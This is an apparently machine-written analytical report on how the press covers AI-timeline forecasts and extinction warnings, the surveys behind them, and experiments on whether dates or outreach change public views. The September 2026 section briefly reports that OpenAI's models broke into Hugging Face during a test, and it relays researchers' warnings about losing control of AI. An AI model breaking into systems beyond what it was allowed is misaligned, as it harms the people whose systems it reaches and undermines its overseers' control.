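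A related suspicion is that forecasts serve as advertising. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), the journalist Karl Bode argues that talk of doom helps technology companies overstate what their software can do and prepares the way for laws that protect them from competitors. He adds that it lets news outlets "chase clicks" without challenging anyone powerful. He exaggerates when he claims that the press had told people software was sentient and about to kill them, at least if he means the warnings themselves, which were about what AI could do by 2030. His point about incentives is harder to dismiss. Predicting an early date helps companies raise money and helps advocates argue for urgent action, so an editor who relies on these two kinds of source will hear early dates from both.

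Bode also thinks that news about distant dangers crowds out news about present ones, such as pollution, harm to workers and the automation of decisions about people's medical care. Lennard (2026) makes the same charge about data centres and military AI in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Counting articles on each subject before and after a wave of warnings would help test this. A reporter could cover both the dates and the nearer harms from the 2023 ESPAI alone, in which 86% of researchers reported substantial or extreme concern about misinformation and 71% about inequality.

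Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent AI sceptic, as saying that "doomers" are fabulous at getting publicity and "truly massive funding," perhaps close to a billion dollars. His figure is a loose guess about a whole movement, and the $4.49 million that the AI Futures Project reported raising would be less than half of one percent of it. Still, a reporter should say who funds a source. Neither of the two articles discussed below about the 2023 survey mentions that Open Philanthropy funded the survey.

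### September 2026

According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, Bloomberg thought that those warning of catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention went to AI's economic prospects. This began to change in late July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In early September, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and the company's president hinted that the age of AGI might have begun.

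On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, replied that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Coxon's thread had more than 170 million views by the time Asianet Newsable published *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

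On 10 September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term." Two days later, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. AI then became the "consensus top story" on American evening news, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). Bonilla writes for a partisan media watchdog that suspects the networks of campaigning for regulation, but he credits CBS with letting viewers decide for themselves. By 15 September, broadcasters were running explainers such as CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

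None of the central claims was new. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* traces them back at least to Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence and raises the question of why a junior researcher's resignation made such an impact. Some earlier warnings had also drawn attention. About six months before Coxon, a viral essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer had compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic, as Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* mentions in its account of a *New York Times* article. But unlike a survey of 1,580 people, a resignation gives reporters a person, a date and a conflict with an employer.

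The warnings also said less about timing than they seemed to. Coxon's "could" has no probability attached. "By the end of the decade" means by about 2030, whereas Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. A forecast of catastrophe does put a lower limit on a timeline, because dangerous AI must exist before it can kill anyone:

P(dangerous AI by *t*) ≥ P(catastrophe by *t*).

Hubinger's figure implies a more than 10% chance that sufficiently dangerous AI will exist by 2036. This is a weak lower bound, since even the 2023 ESPAI curve reaches 10% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2027. Someone who accepted that curve could therefore agree with Hubinger about the danger without expecting anything sooner than the surveyed researchers did.

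Reporters were poorly placed to judge the estimates. A Fox News columnist admitted that journalists have little idea how serious the threat is, and asked how reporters who cover everything from politics to war could know when people in the industry can't agree. Formosa Deportiva reposted the column in Spanish as *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*. Prospect complains that reporters responded by deferring to insiders. When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable," the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Critics of the industry, by contrast, ended up in what the linguist Emily Bender calls the "sceptics box."

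Some commentators doubted that the story had spread by itself. Epelboin (2026), in *L'Humanité détruite par l'IA ?*, raised the possibility of an orchestrated campaign to protect American companies from China's openly available models. Asianet Newsable, citing the technology publication Pirate Wires, reported that a communications firm that has worked for AI safety advocates tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. Coxon told Fox News that no third party had worked with him on his campaign, and neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. Professional booking would help explain how he got on television so quickly, but it would not affect whether he is right. The Dutch group had also hired a publicist.

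The surveys gained press attention as background to other news. Portfolio opened its article on the 2024 ESPAI with the almost daily warnings of the preceding weeks, then used the survey to show that such worries extended well beyond a few outspoken insiders. Bloomberg cited the Forecasting Research Institute's panels as the best attempt it knew of to put numbers on the question. Even so, Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers."

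### From the paper to the article

In *Katja Grace*, a short 2024 profile in TIME, Grace says she hopes her surveys correct the impression people get from "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter." The profile also shows how much of a result press coverage can leave out.

TIME told readers that researchers had changed their expectations of when AI might achieve "human-level machine intelligence" and "replace every working individual." The first phrase should be "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The second sounds more like full automation of labor (FAOL), which has a 50% date 69 years later than HLMI's. It goes further than even FAOL, which requires only that the machines could be built. The only date in the profile is 2027, for a 10% chance of HLMI, so a reader might well conclude that researchers saw a 10% chance of everybody losing their job by then.

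The profile adds that this 10% date was a decade earlier than in the previous survey. The surveyors' abstract reports a change of 13 years, but for the 50% date. Perhaps the writer attached that change to the wrong date, or compared 2027 with 2037, the same survey's 10% date for FAOL. TIME also wrote that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but just over 70% of them said it deserved more priority.

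The second article, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, appeared in October 2025, just after the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2023 survey. It said that researchers had released the survey "this month," but they had made the results public in January 2024. The answers were two years old, and AI Impacts had already collected newer ones, from which it would later publish a 50% date of 2042.

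| What the survey found or assumed | TIME | PYMNTS |
|---|---|---|
| Science continues without major disruption | Kept | Left out |
| 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 | Kept | Kept |
| 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 | Left out | Kept |
| 50% chance of FAOL by 2116 | Left out, and the idea merged with HLMI | Kept, with a wrong explanation |
| Answers collected in October 2023 | Left out | Left out |

PYMNTS reported the numbers better, giving two points on the HLMI curve and the FAOL date, and it kept the word "feasible." But it explained the gap between 2047 and 2116 as a "long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation," although both questions were about feasibility. It also called the survey the largest to date, though a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, published earlier in 2025, had 53% more respondents.

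The surveyors' release schedule made the mistake about dates easier to make. Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that her team released the results early because journal publication is "costly and slow" and results are more interesting sooner. The press therefore has two publication dates for one set of answers, and peer review makes the later date look like the real one. AI Impacts could reduce the confusion by putting the month of the fieldwork in each paper's title.

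Portfolio's report on the 2024 survey shows that a news article can include most of the important information. It defines HLMI, gives both 50% dates and says that the surveyors don't know why the dates are so far apart. A note on method gives the number of invitations, the response rate, the likely shortage of people from leading companies and the age of the data. The report also explains that the percentages are expert guesses about something without precedent, not measured frequencies.

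The press gives even less space to disagreement among respondents. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania summarises the risk answers from the same survey in one sentence, giving a lower quartile of 1%, a median of 10% and an upper quartile of 25%. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything." The spread in dates could be reported as briefly. Of the researchers asked in 2023 for the year by which human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, the middle 70% gave years from 2030 to 2073.

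### The 23% that was not a probability

Sometimes the error occurs before any journalist is involved. In LEAP's first survey, the average expert predicted that at the end of 2030, 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened.

A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's report described this as the probability that panelists would choose the rapid scenario, which changed its meaning. The main text changed the meaning again by reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the scenario itself. The online announcement made the same claim and contrasted the figure with company leaders' bold predictions.

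By mid-November 2025, a reader on an online forum was objecting to the report, first because participants had to choose the best match among three scenarios, even though the slow one already had robots loading dishwashers in some homes. A co-author soon agreed to add the words "best matching."

The second complaint, that an expected share of the panel is not the probability of a scenario, took longer to get across. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The author at first defended the institute's wording, arguing that the panel's collective judgement was standing in for the truth. The reader then enlisted a second critic, who was better known for mathematical arguments.

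Some algebra shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, a share *a* of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, a share *b* will choose "rapid" anyway. The expert should answer

share = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

With *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer 36%, and an expert who answers 23% gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. An expert's answer and probability would both be 23% if the panel were always unanimous and right. Nobody asked the experts for *a* and *b*, so the published figure can't be converted into a probability.

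Participants may not have answered the question as written. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted that he had misread it. The answers may mix predicted shares with probabilities of rapid progress.

By 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording is accurate but hard to use in a headline. The institute defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may dispute which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the forecasts can be scored. It added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, and the second critic accepted this point. The same critic suggested asking experts for both their own probability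 and the expected vote, which would keep the scoring and give reporters a figure they could take at face value.

After the correction, an automatically generated summary beneath the announcement still reported that experts gave "only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress. Short findings are the most likely to lose a qualifier, but another reader had meanwhile asked the institute for more "snack-sized" ones, and it replied that it had heard similar requests and had the idea on its list.

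### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments in which people noticed when a figure was presented as uncertain, but trusted it and its source only slightly less. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, although people who publish figures often assume that a range will make readers trust them less. The experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and used topics such as immigration and global warming. Some participants saw a figure alone, and others saw it with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

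Words convey probability less precisely than numbers. In a 1986 experiment by Wallsten and colleagues, different people assigned different probabilities to the same common expressions of likelihood. Readers will therefore interpret a headline that human-level AI "could" arrive by 2047 in different ways, while "a 50% chance by 2047" at least gives them all the same number.

These results don't apply directly to AI timelines, because the BBC's readers were judging facts about the present. Ranges for such facts are usually modest, while a range for HLMI can cover a century. Weather forecasts are a closer comparison because they can turn out wrong. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people decide each night whether to pay for salting roads. Those who got a probability of freezing along with the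 predicted temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who didn't. They were also less inclined to ignore the forecasts when these became less accurate. That is encouraging for forecasters who worry about losing credibility if they name a year and turn out to be wrong, though readers can't check HLMI forecasts against a new result each day.

Reporting that experts disagree may damage trust more than reporting a range does. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, found that disagreement between scientists generally had negative effects on audiences in experiments, while numerical ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive reflect both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, and an averaged curve doesn't separate the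 two. A reporter who writes "a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047" will probably lose less trust than one who writes that experts disagree by decades, but readers won't learn that much of the spread is disagreement.

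## Whether telling people a date changes their views

Readers can trust a forecast without changing their views on AI. Advocates who publicise early dates hope to worry people and win support for action. Whether that works depends partly on what people already believe, since a forecast that matches their own gives them no reason to revise theirs.

### What the public already expects

Many Americans expected human-level machines soon even before ChatGPT. In a 2018 survey reported in *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also averaged the respondents' probability curves, using the ESPAI surveyors' method, and got a 50% chance by 2026, compared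 with 2061 for the researchers in the 2016 ESPAI.

The standard was lower than ESPAI's high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains a gap of 35 years. They cite a pilot survey from July 2017 in which the median estimate was a 44% chance by 2027. They say the pilot used ESPAI's definition, but the wording they print requires only "the intelligence of an average human being," a much easier standard than HLMI, so the pilot doesn't settle whether the lower standard explains the gap.

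The question format gives them a better argument. The public got only fixed-years questions, which lead researchers to give later dates than fixed-probability questions do. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers who got fixed-years questions gave HLMI a median 10% chance within ten years. Five years earlier, the public had given 54% for a ten-year period, and the easier definition is unlikely to account for all of that difference.

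The gap remained among the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering. They gave a median probability of 50% by 2028, though they were less sure than the others about 2068 (73%).

The Sentience Institute, which tracks American attitudes to AI, got even earlier dates in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The institute left the terms undefined to record what people already understood by them, so someone who took AGI to mean a better chatbot could have correctly answered "two years". The lack of definitions makes the answers hard to compare with those from other surveys.

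Most Swedes, by contrast, seem not to expect AI to lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in 2024 and got 1,026 responses. About 72% said AI would not lead to such machines, and only 13% expected them within ten years.

Respondents could say only that AI "will" or "will not" lead to such machines, and the researchers counted "will not" as "never." Someone who saw a 45% chance would reasonably have chosen "will not," so the result doesn't mean that 72% of Swedes give such machines no chance. The question was also about jobs, and AI researchers give far later dates when a question is worded that way, as Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge.

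The Swedish answers aren't entirely consistent either. About 34% of respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, while only 28% expected machines to match humans at every job. A superintelligence might conceivably be unable to do some physical jobs, but it seems more likely that people answered each question without thinking about the other.

The minority who expected machines to match humans at every job gave fairly early dates, with a median answer of 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. According to the paper's abstract, respondents projected AGI "beyond 20 years," but only 5.4% of them chose that option.

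The most recent figures come from Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares 10,980 US adults, surveyed by the polling firm Morning Consult in August 2026, with 1,334 Anthropic staff. The table also includes some results from a TecnoAndroid news report, *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. The last two rows cover only employed US adults.

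| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study like a skilled professional | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | over 50% |
| Average share of their own work that people expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |

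The 39% leaves out people who answered "don't know." *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that 12–21% did, depending on the question. Counting them would reduce the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery to 31–34%. Morning Consult drew its sample from people who had signed up for an online panel, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a public that finds AI only modestly useful, while many of the people building it fear it could destroy humanity. But the two groups in Anthropic's survey roughly agree about what AI can do now, at least on complex tasks, and disagree about how fast it will improve.

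Sacher and colleagues attribute this gap to different experience of AI. Anthropic staff do report getting more out of it, with 59% saying a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. TecnoAndroid objects that if privileged access explained the gap, the two groups should also disagree about the present. Another possibility is that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. Once hired, they also have a financial interest in being right.

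### Early dates but modest progress

The early dates from the American surveys seem to conflict with LEAP, where the public expected less progress than experts did on most concrete questions. If the public expects human-level AI decades earlier than researchers do, it should also expect faster progress along the way.

The difference may be partly because these were different people answering in different years, but one person could easily give both kinds of answer. Someone who has no idea how fast AI is advancing may tell a pollster that the chance of human-level machines within ten years is 50%, meaning "I don't know." If the question is how well AI will do at a particular task by 2030, the same person may start from what AI can do today and add a little. Both answers come from not knowing, even though the first looks like a short timeline and the second looks like scepticism.

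The 2018 results partly fit this explanation. The median for ten years ahead was close to 50%, and the middle half of respondents gave between 30% and 70%. But the medians rose to 70% and 88% for the later years, so people weren't answering "fifty-fifty" every time. They may have had real expectations, or just seen that a later deadline should get a higher number.

People also seem more cautious when a question is about something they know well. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. In Anthropic's survey, nearly two in five adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, yet the average worker thought AI would be able to do only 28% of their own work. Most people can list the awkward parts of their own job but know little about what a Nobel-level discovery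 involves. ESPAI respondents who had to think about particular occupations also gave later dates.

The AIMS result does not prove that the public already accepts short timelines. The Sentience Institute, which ran the survey, argued that if people expect AGI or superintelligence within five years, policymakers should expect more support for AI legislation. The best way to test that is to give different people different dates and compare their support for legislation.

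### An experiment with three dates

To test whether telling people a date changes their views, Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University and Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, questioned 2,440 US adults in March 2024. (Zhang also co-wrote the reports on the 2018 public survey and the 2016 ESPAI.) They randomly assigned each person to a control group, which got no timeline, or to one of three groups that read a short text about "transformative AI."

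In each text, experts predicted that progress in robotics and machine learning could let machines take over many kinds of work, including the jobs of nurses, teachers, legal clerks and software engineers. The predicted year for the arrival of such machines was 2026 in one text, 2030 in another and 2060 in the last.

Participants then estimated when machines would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They rated their worry about job loss and gave their views on policies including a universal basic income, retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

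According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups given a timeline were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences didn't differ.

UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), gives two versions of this result. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. It later reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry, and that people who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about a distant one. The abstract supports the later version. Participants who read about AI's rapid development also predicted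 that automation might come somewhat sooner, but the texts didn't meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur.

A simple calculation shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Measured in standard deviations (SD) of the answers, the standard error of a difference between two such groups is

√(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057.

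An effect normally counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, which here means 0.11 SD. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that is between five and six percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of three or four points, which might matter in a close vote but is much smaller than the change in public opinion advocates hope for.

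Combining the three groups compares 1,830 people with 610, and the standard error falls to

√(1/1830 + 1/610) ≈ 0.047.

Suppose every text raised worry by 0.1 SD, whatever year it gave. Each group's result would then tend to fall just short of significance, but the combined result would tend to be significant. One of the three groups might also reach significance on its own by chance. Menon and Zhang found roughly this pattern, so their results are consistent with a small effect of reading about threatened jobs and no effect of the year.

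A significant rise in worry with the 2060 forecast but not the 2026 one doesn't show that the 2060 forecast caused more worry, although ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that it did. If the 2060 text had raised worry by 0.12 SD and the 2026 text by 0.08 SD, only the 2060 result would have been significant, but the 0.04 SD difference between them would have been smaller than its standard error.

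### Why the year made so little difference

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than an imminent date. One way to think about this is to suppose that readers move part of the way from their own date to the one in the text:

new date = (1 − *w*) × old date + *w* × date in the text,

where *w* is the weight they give the text. Because of random assignment, the average old date should be about the same in each group. If people gave every text the same weight, the 2026 and 2060 groups would end up 34*w* years apart. A weight of 10% would separate them by 3.4 years. If the dates hardly moved, people either gave all the texts very little weight or gave less to the early date.

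Disbelief in the early date can't by itself explain why worry rose in the 2060 group. Worry should have fallen among people who had expected job-threatening AI by 2035 and came to believe the 2060 text, but it might well have risen among those who had expected such AI never to arrive. Many people hold the latter view. In Anthropic's survey, between 19% and 40% of US adults, depending on the task, thought AI would never be able to do it. They may find 2060 distant enough to be believable but close enough to be unwelcome. This explanation is plausible, but Menon and Zhang didn't test whether the credibility of the forecasts mattered, and the difference it is meant to explain may be due to chance.

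Menon and Zhang also call people's beliefs about automation "stubborn." By March 2024, ChatGPT had been available for 16 months, and a person who already expected AGI by 2025, as the median AIMS respondent did, would have learned nothing alarming from a text about 2026. But the public's dates don't look like firm beliefs. They vary enormously with the question, and people should easily give up a date they had never thought much about. People may instead hold on to the belief that their own job is safe, which a text about experts' views of nurses and teachers is unlikely to change.

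If so, a message that changed people's expectations about their own jobs might have more influence. In Anthropic's survey, people who thought AI would be able to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong among the public and the staff. This is only a correlation, though, and people may be gloomy about the economy and their own jobs for the same reason.

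The texts were also short, and a few sentences in a questionnaire have less influence than months of news or a half-hour film. But their shortness is probably not the whole explanation, because participants answered right after reading, when any effect should have been near its strongest. According to the abstract, earlier research on other subjects also found that people who felt closer to a risk didn't necessarily become more supportive of policies against it.

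The focus on jobs is a more serious limitation for advocates who want to slow AI development or make it safer. Some people who believe that AI will threaten jobs within two years may want retraining to start at once, while others may conclude that there is no longer time for it, and these opposite reactions would cancel out in the average. Someone who favours a basic income as a remedy for poverty has no reason to change that view when a forecast changes.

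None of this evidence shows whether a date would change support for safety tests on new AI systems or for an international treaty. The closest policy in the experiment was limiting automation, and the shorter timelines generally didn't increase support for that either. This result counts against the Sentience Institute's argument but doesn't refute it, because limits on automation protect workers from machines that already exist, while a treaty could stop companies from building new ones.

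### Repeated messages and opinion in 2026

Menon and Zhang questioned each person only once, so their results can't show how people respond to hearing early dates repeatedly. Repetition could make a date familiar and therefore easier to believe, or it could make people stop listening, especially once some of the dates have passed. Anyone who remembers reading the 2026 text can now compare it with what has happened to software engineers, teachers and nurses.

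The experiment also came before the AI 2027 scenario and the warnings of September 2026. Some evidence suggests that expectations changed that month. Morning Consult put Anthropic's questions to another 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, and NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The share in August was 39%. Chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about two points, even if only half of each sample had answered the question.

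But that was the largest change on any question, so it exaggerates how much opinion moved overall. Anthropic also used an economic model to calculate the growth that people's answers implied. The median respondent's answers implied US growth in 2030 of 5.4% in the August survey and 5.6% in the September one. Because nobody randomly assigned Americans to hear the news or miss it, the change in September could have come from the warnings, new AI products or something else.

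A repeat of the experiment would need new dates and more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.1)² ≈ 1,570

people. Four groups would take about 6,300, over two and a half times as many as Menon and Zhang had but far fewer than Morning Consult questioned in August. It would help to ask everyone for their own date first, and to ask afterwards how believable the text was. A control group that read the same text without a year would separate the effect of the date from that of reading about threatened jobs.

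According to ScienceBlog, Menon and Zhang suggest questioning the same people several times, which would show whether an effect lasts. Anthropic plans to regularly repeat a different survey, the Anthropic Public Record, for which it questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Repeating it should show how opinion changes as AI advances, but without random assignment it can't show whether hearing a date contributed to those changes.

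## Whether outreach about AI risk raises public awareness

Menon and Zhang found that the year in a forecast had little effect on what people thought. But most campaigns that mention an early date are mainly meant to warn people about what might follow, and researchers have tested such warnings more often than dates. Those who tested warnings tend to report larger effects, though many of their studies lack a control group and several come from advocates.

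The Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group that placed opinion pieces in newspapers, has asked Americans the same question about extinction since December 2022. The group aims to reduce existential risk by informing public debate, so it has an interest in finding that such outreach works.

### Who counts as aware

The group asks people to list, in order of probability, three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts anyone who names AI as aware of the risk. "Robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" does not.

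An open question like this avoids suggesting the answer. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 17% picked AI from a list of possible threats to human survival. In summer 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults nearly the same open question as the Dutch group, and estimated that only 9% would name AI. The figure was lower even though most of its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two each.

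However, the open-ended question measures which dangers come to mind, not which ones people have heard of. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's results pointed out that someone may know the argument about AI and still think other risks are more likely. The group's author agreed but doubted that it mattered much, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction. The British answers suggest that many people can in fact name three risks without mentioning AI. Climate change appeared in 58% of the answers, nuclear and similar weapons in 42%, pandemics in 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events in 25%.

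The share of people naming AI can also rise because another fear fades. Rethink Priorities suspected something similar when voters for the Reform party, who mentioned climate change less than most, tended to mention AI more. Covid was fresher in people's memories in December 2022, so part of the rise since then may come from people naming AI where they would once have named pandemics. The group could check this by publishing the shares for the other risks.

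### One article or video at a time

In the first study, which Alexia Georgiadis wrote up for the Existential Risk Observatory, American and Dutch participants answered the question, read an article or watched a video about AI risk, and answered again. The study surveyed 500 people in ten groups of 50. Georgiadis counted participants as more aware if they named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. On average 40% did, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

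The 40% is hard to interpret because it counts anyone who moved AI down the list as showing no effect, so careless or changeable answers can only raise the figure. The average probability is better evidence because rises and falls cancel out.

Neither measure had a control group. People who are asked the same question about extinction again, just after watching a video about AI wiping out humanity, can easily guess what the researchers are interested in, and the video is still on their minds. It's perhaps more surprising that so many of them didn't change their answers.

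In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with seven more items and 350 Americans, again 50 for each item. This time it also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Became more aware | Rise in average probability of extinction | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
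| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | – | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The group suggests that trusted outlets persuade more people. Over 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. But with 50 people per item, the standard error of the difference between The Economist and Fox News is

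√(0.52 × 0.48 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.096.

The 22-point difference is just large enough to be significant, but it is also the largest of the many one could pick from the table. The 18-point difference between CNN and Fox News is slightly too small to be significant.

The two Time articles also count against trust in the publisher as the main explanation, since one raised the average probability by 11 points and the other by 4. The items differed in their speakers and arguments as well as their publishers, so the effect of trust is hard to separate out. Readers of the first study had the same difficulty explaining why a CNN clip seemed to do especially well. One credited Stephen Hawking's reputation, and another thought it might be the smooth speaking of James Barrat, who was also in the clip. A proper test of trust would show everyone the same article but vary the newspaper's name.

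Longer articles also tended to raise awareness more, with a slight trend in the same direction for videos. There were exceptions, such as a Washington Post article that had a much smaller effect than a Salon article of about the same length. Long articles may work better because they have room for more explanation, or the long ones may just have been better articles. The group could find out by testing one article cut to several lengths.

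### How much of the effect lasts

Nobody questioned these participants again, so the studies don't show how long the effects last. According to the summary of the first study, about half of such effects tend to persist, but this figure comes from earlier research on other subjects. The group had similarly written in *Existential Risk Observatory results and 2022 targets* that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an opinion piece and that about half of these changes last.

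The likely origin is an experiment by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), reported in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces or none. Reading a piece shifted opinions on the policy it discussed by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least a month. The gap between readers and the control group closed by about half in the first ten days, then changed little up to day 30 (World Economic Forum, 2018).

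Halving the 40% doesn't show that a fifth of viewers stay more aware. Coppock and colleagues measured a difference from a control group, whereas some unknown part of the 40% is noise or an attempt to give the expected answer, and there is no reason for that part to last. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes two reasons why effects might fade. People may give the answer they think the researchers want only while the researchers' message is fresh, or they may forget what they read. Forgetting seems a particular problem for awareness, because a reader can keep an opinion about a tax after forgetting the article that prompted it, but has to remember AI to name it.

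### Support for a pause

Participants in April 2023 also said whether they thought AI laboratories should pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and whether the government should impose a pause if the laboratories didn't act quickly. The Existential Risk Observatory gives these averages.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause: yes | 24% | 39% |
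| Laboratories should pause: yes or maybe | 61% | 73% |
| Government should impose a pause: yes | 22% | 35% |
| Government should impose a pause: yes or maybe | 56% | 69% |

The Observatory concludes that most participants thought AI development should stop or that a pause should be considered, but this is true only if "maybe" answers are counted. The campaign group PauseAI omits that distinction when it lists the Observatory's finding that American support for a government pause rose from 56% to 66%. The 56% matches the share who answered "yes" or "maybe" in 2023 before seeing any article, when only 22% answered "yes." The 66% presumably includes "maybe" answers too.

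The CNN and CNBC items moved opinion most, and 54% said afterwards that laboratories should pause. In both items an expert explicitly recommended a pause, so the result doesn't show that people who learn about the risk come to favour one on their own. After a Fox News item, the share saying "yes" fell.

Participants also rated how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale after the CNN video and Yudkowsky's article, but by 0.1 and 0.3 after the Fox News items. This question comes closest to measuring action, but the referendum was hypothetical, and people who oppose a pause could also become more eager to vote.

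Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, asked similar questions in an experiment. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group that read nothing or to read one of three articles about AI risk, written in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. The fearful article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group.

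All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, which described efforts to reduce the risk, though the differences between the articles weren't significant. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause the most. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles also said they were more likely to look for information or talk about the subject, but the effects were small.

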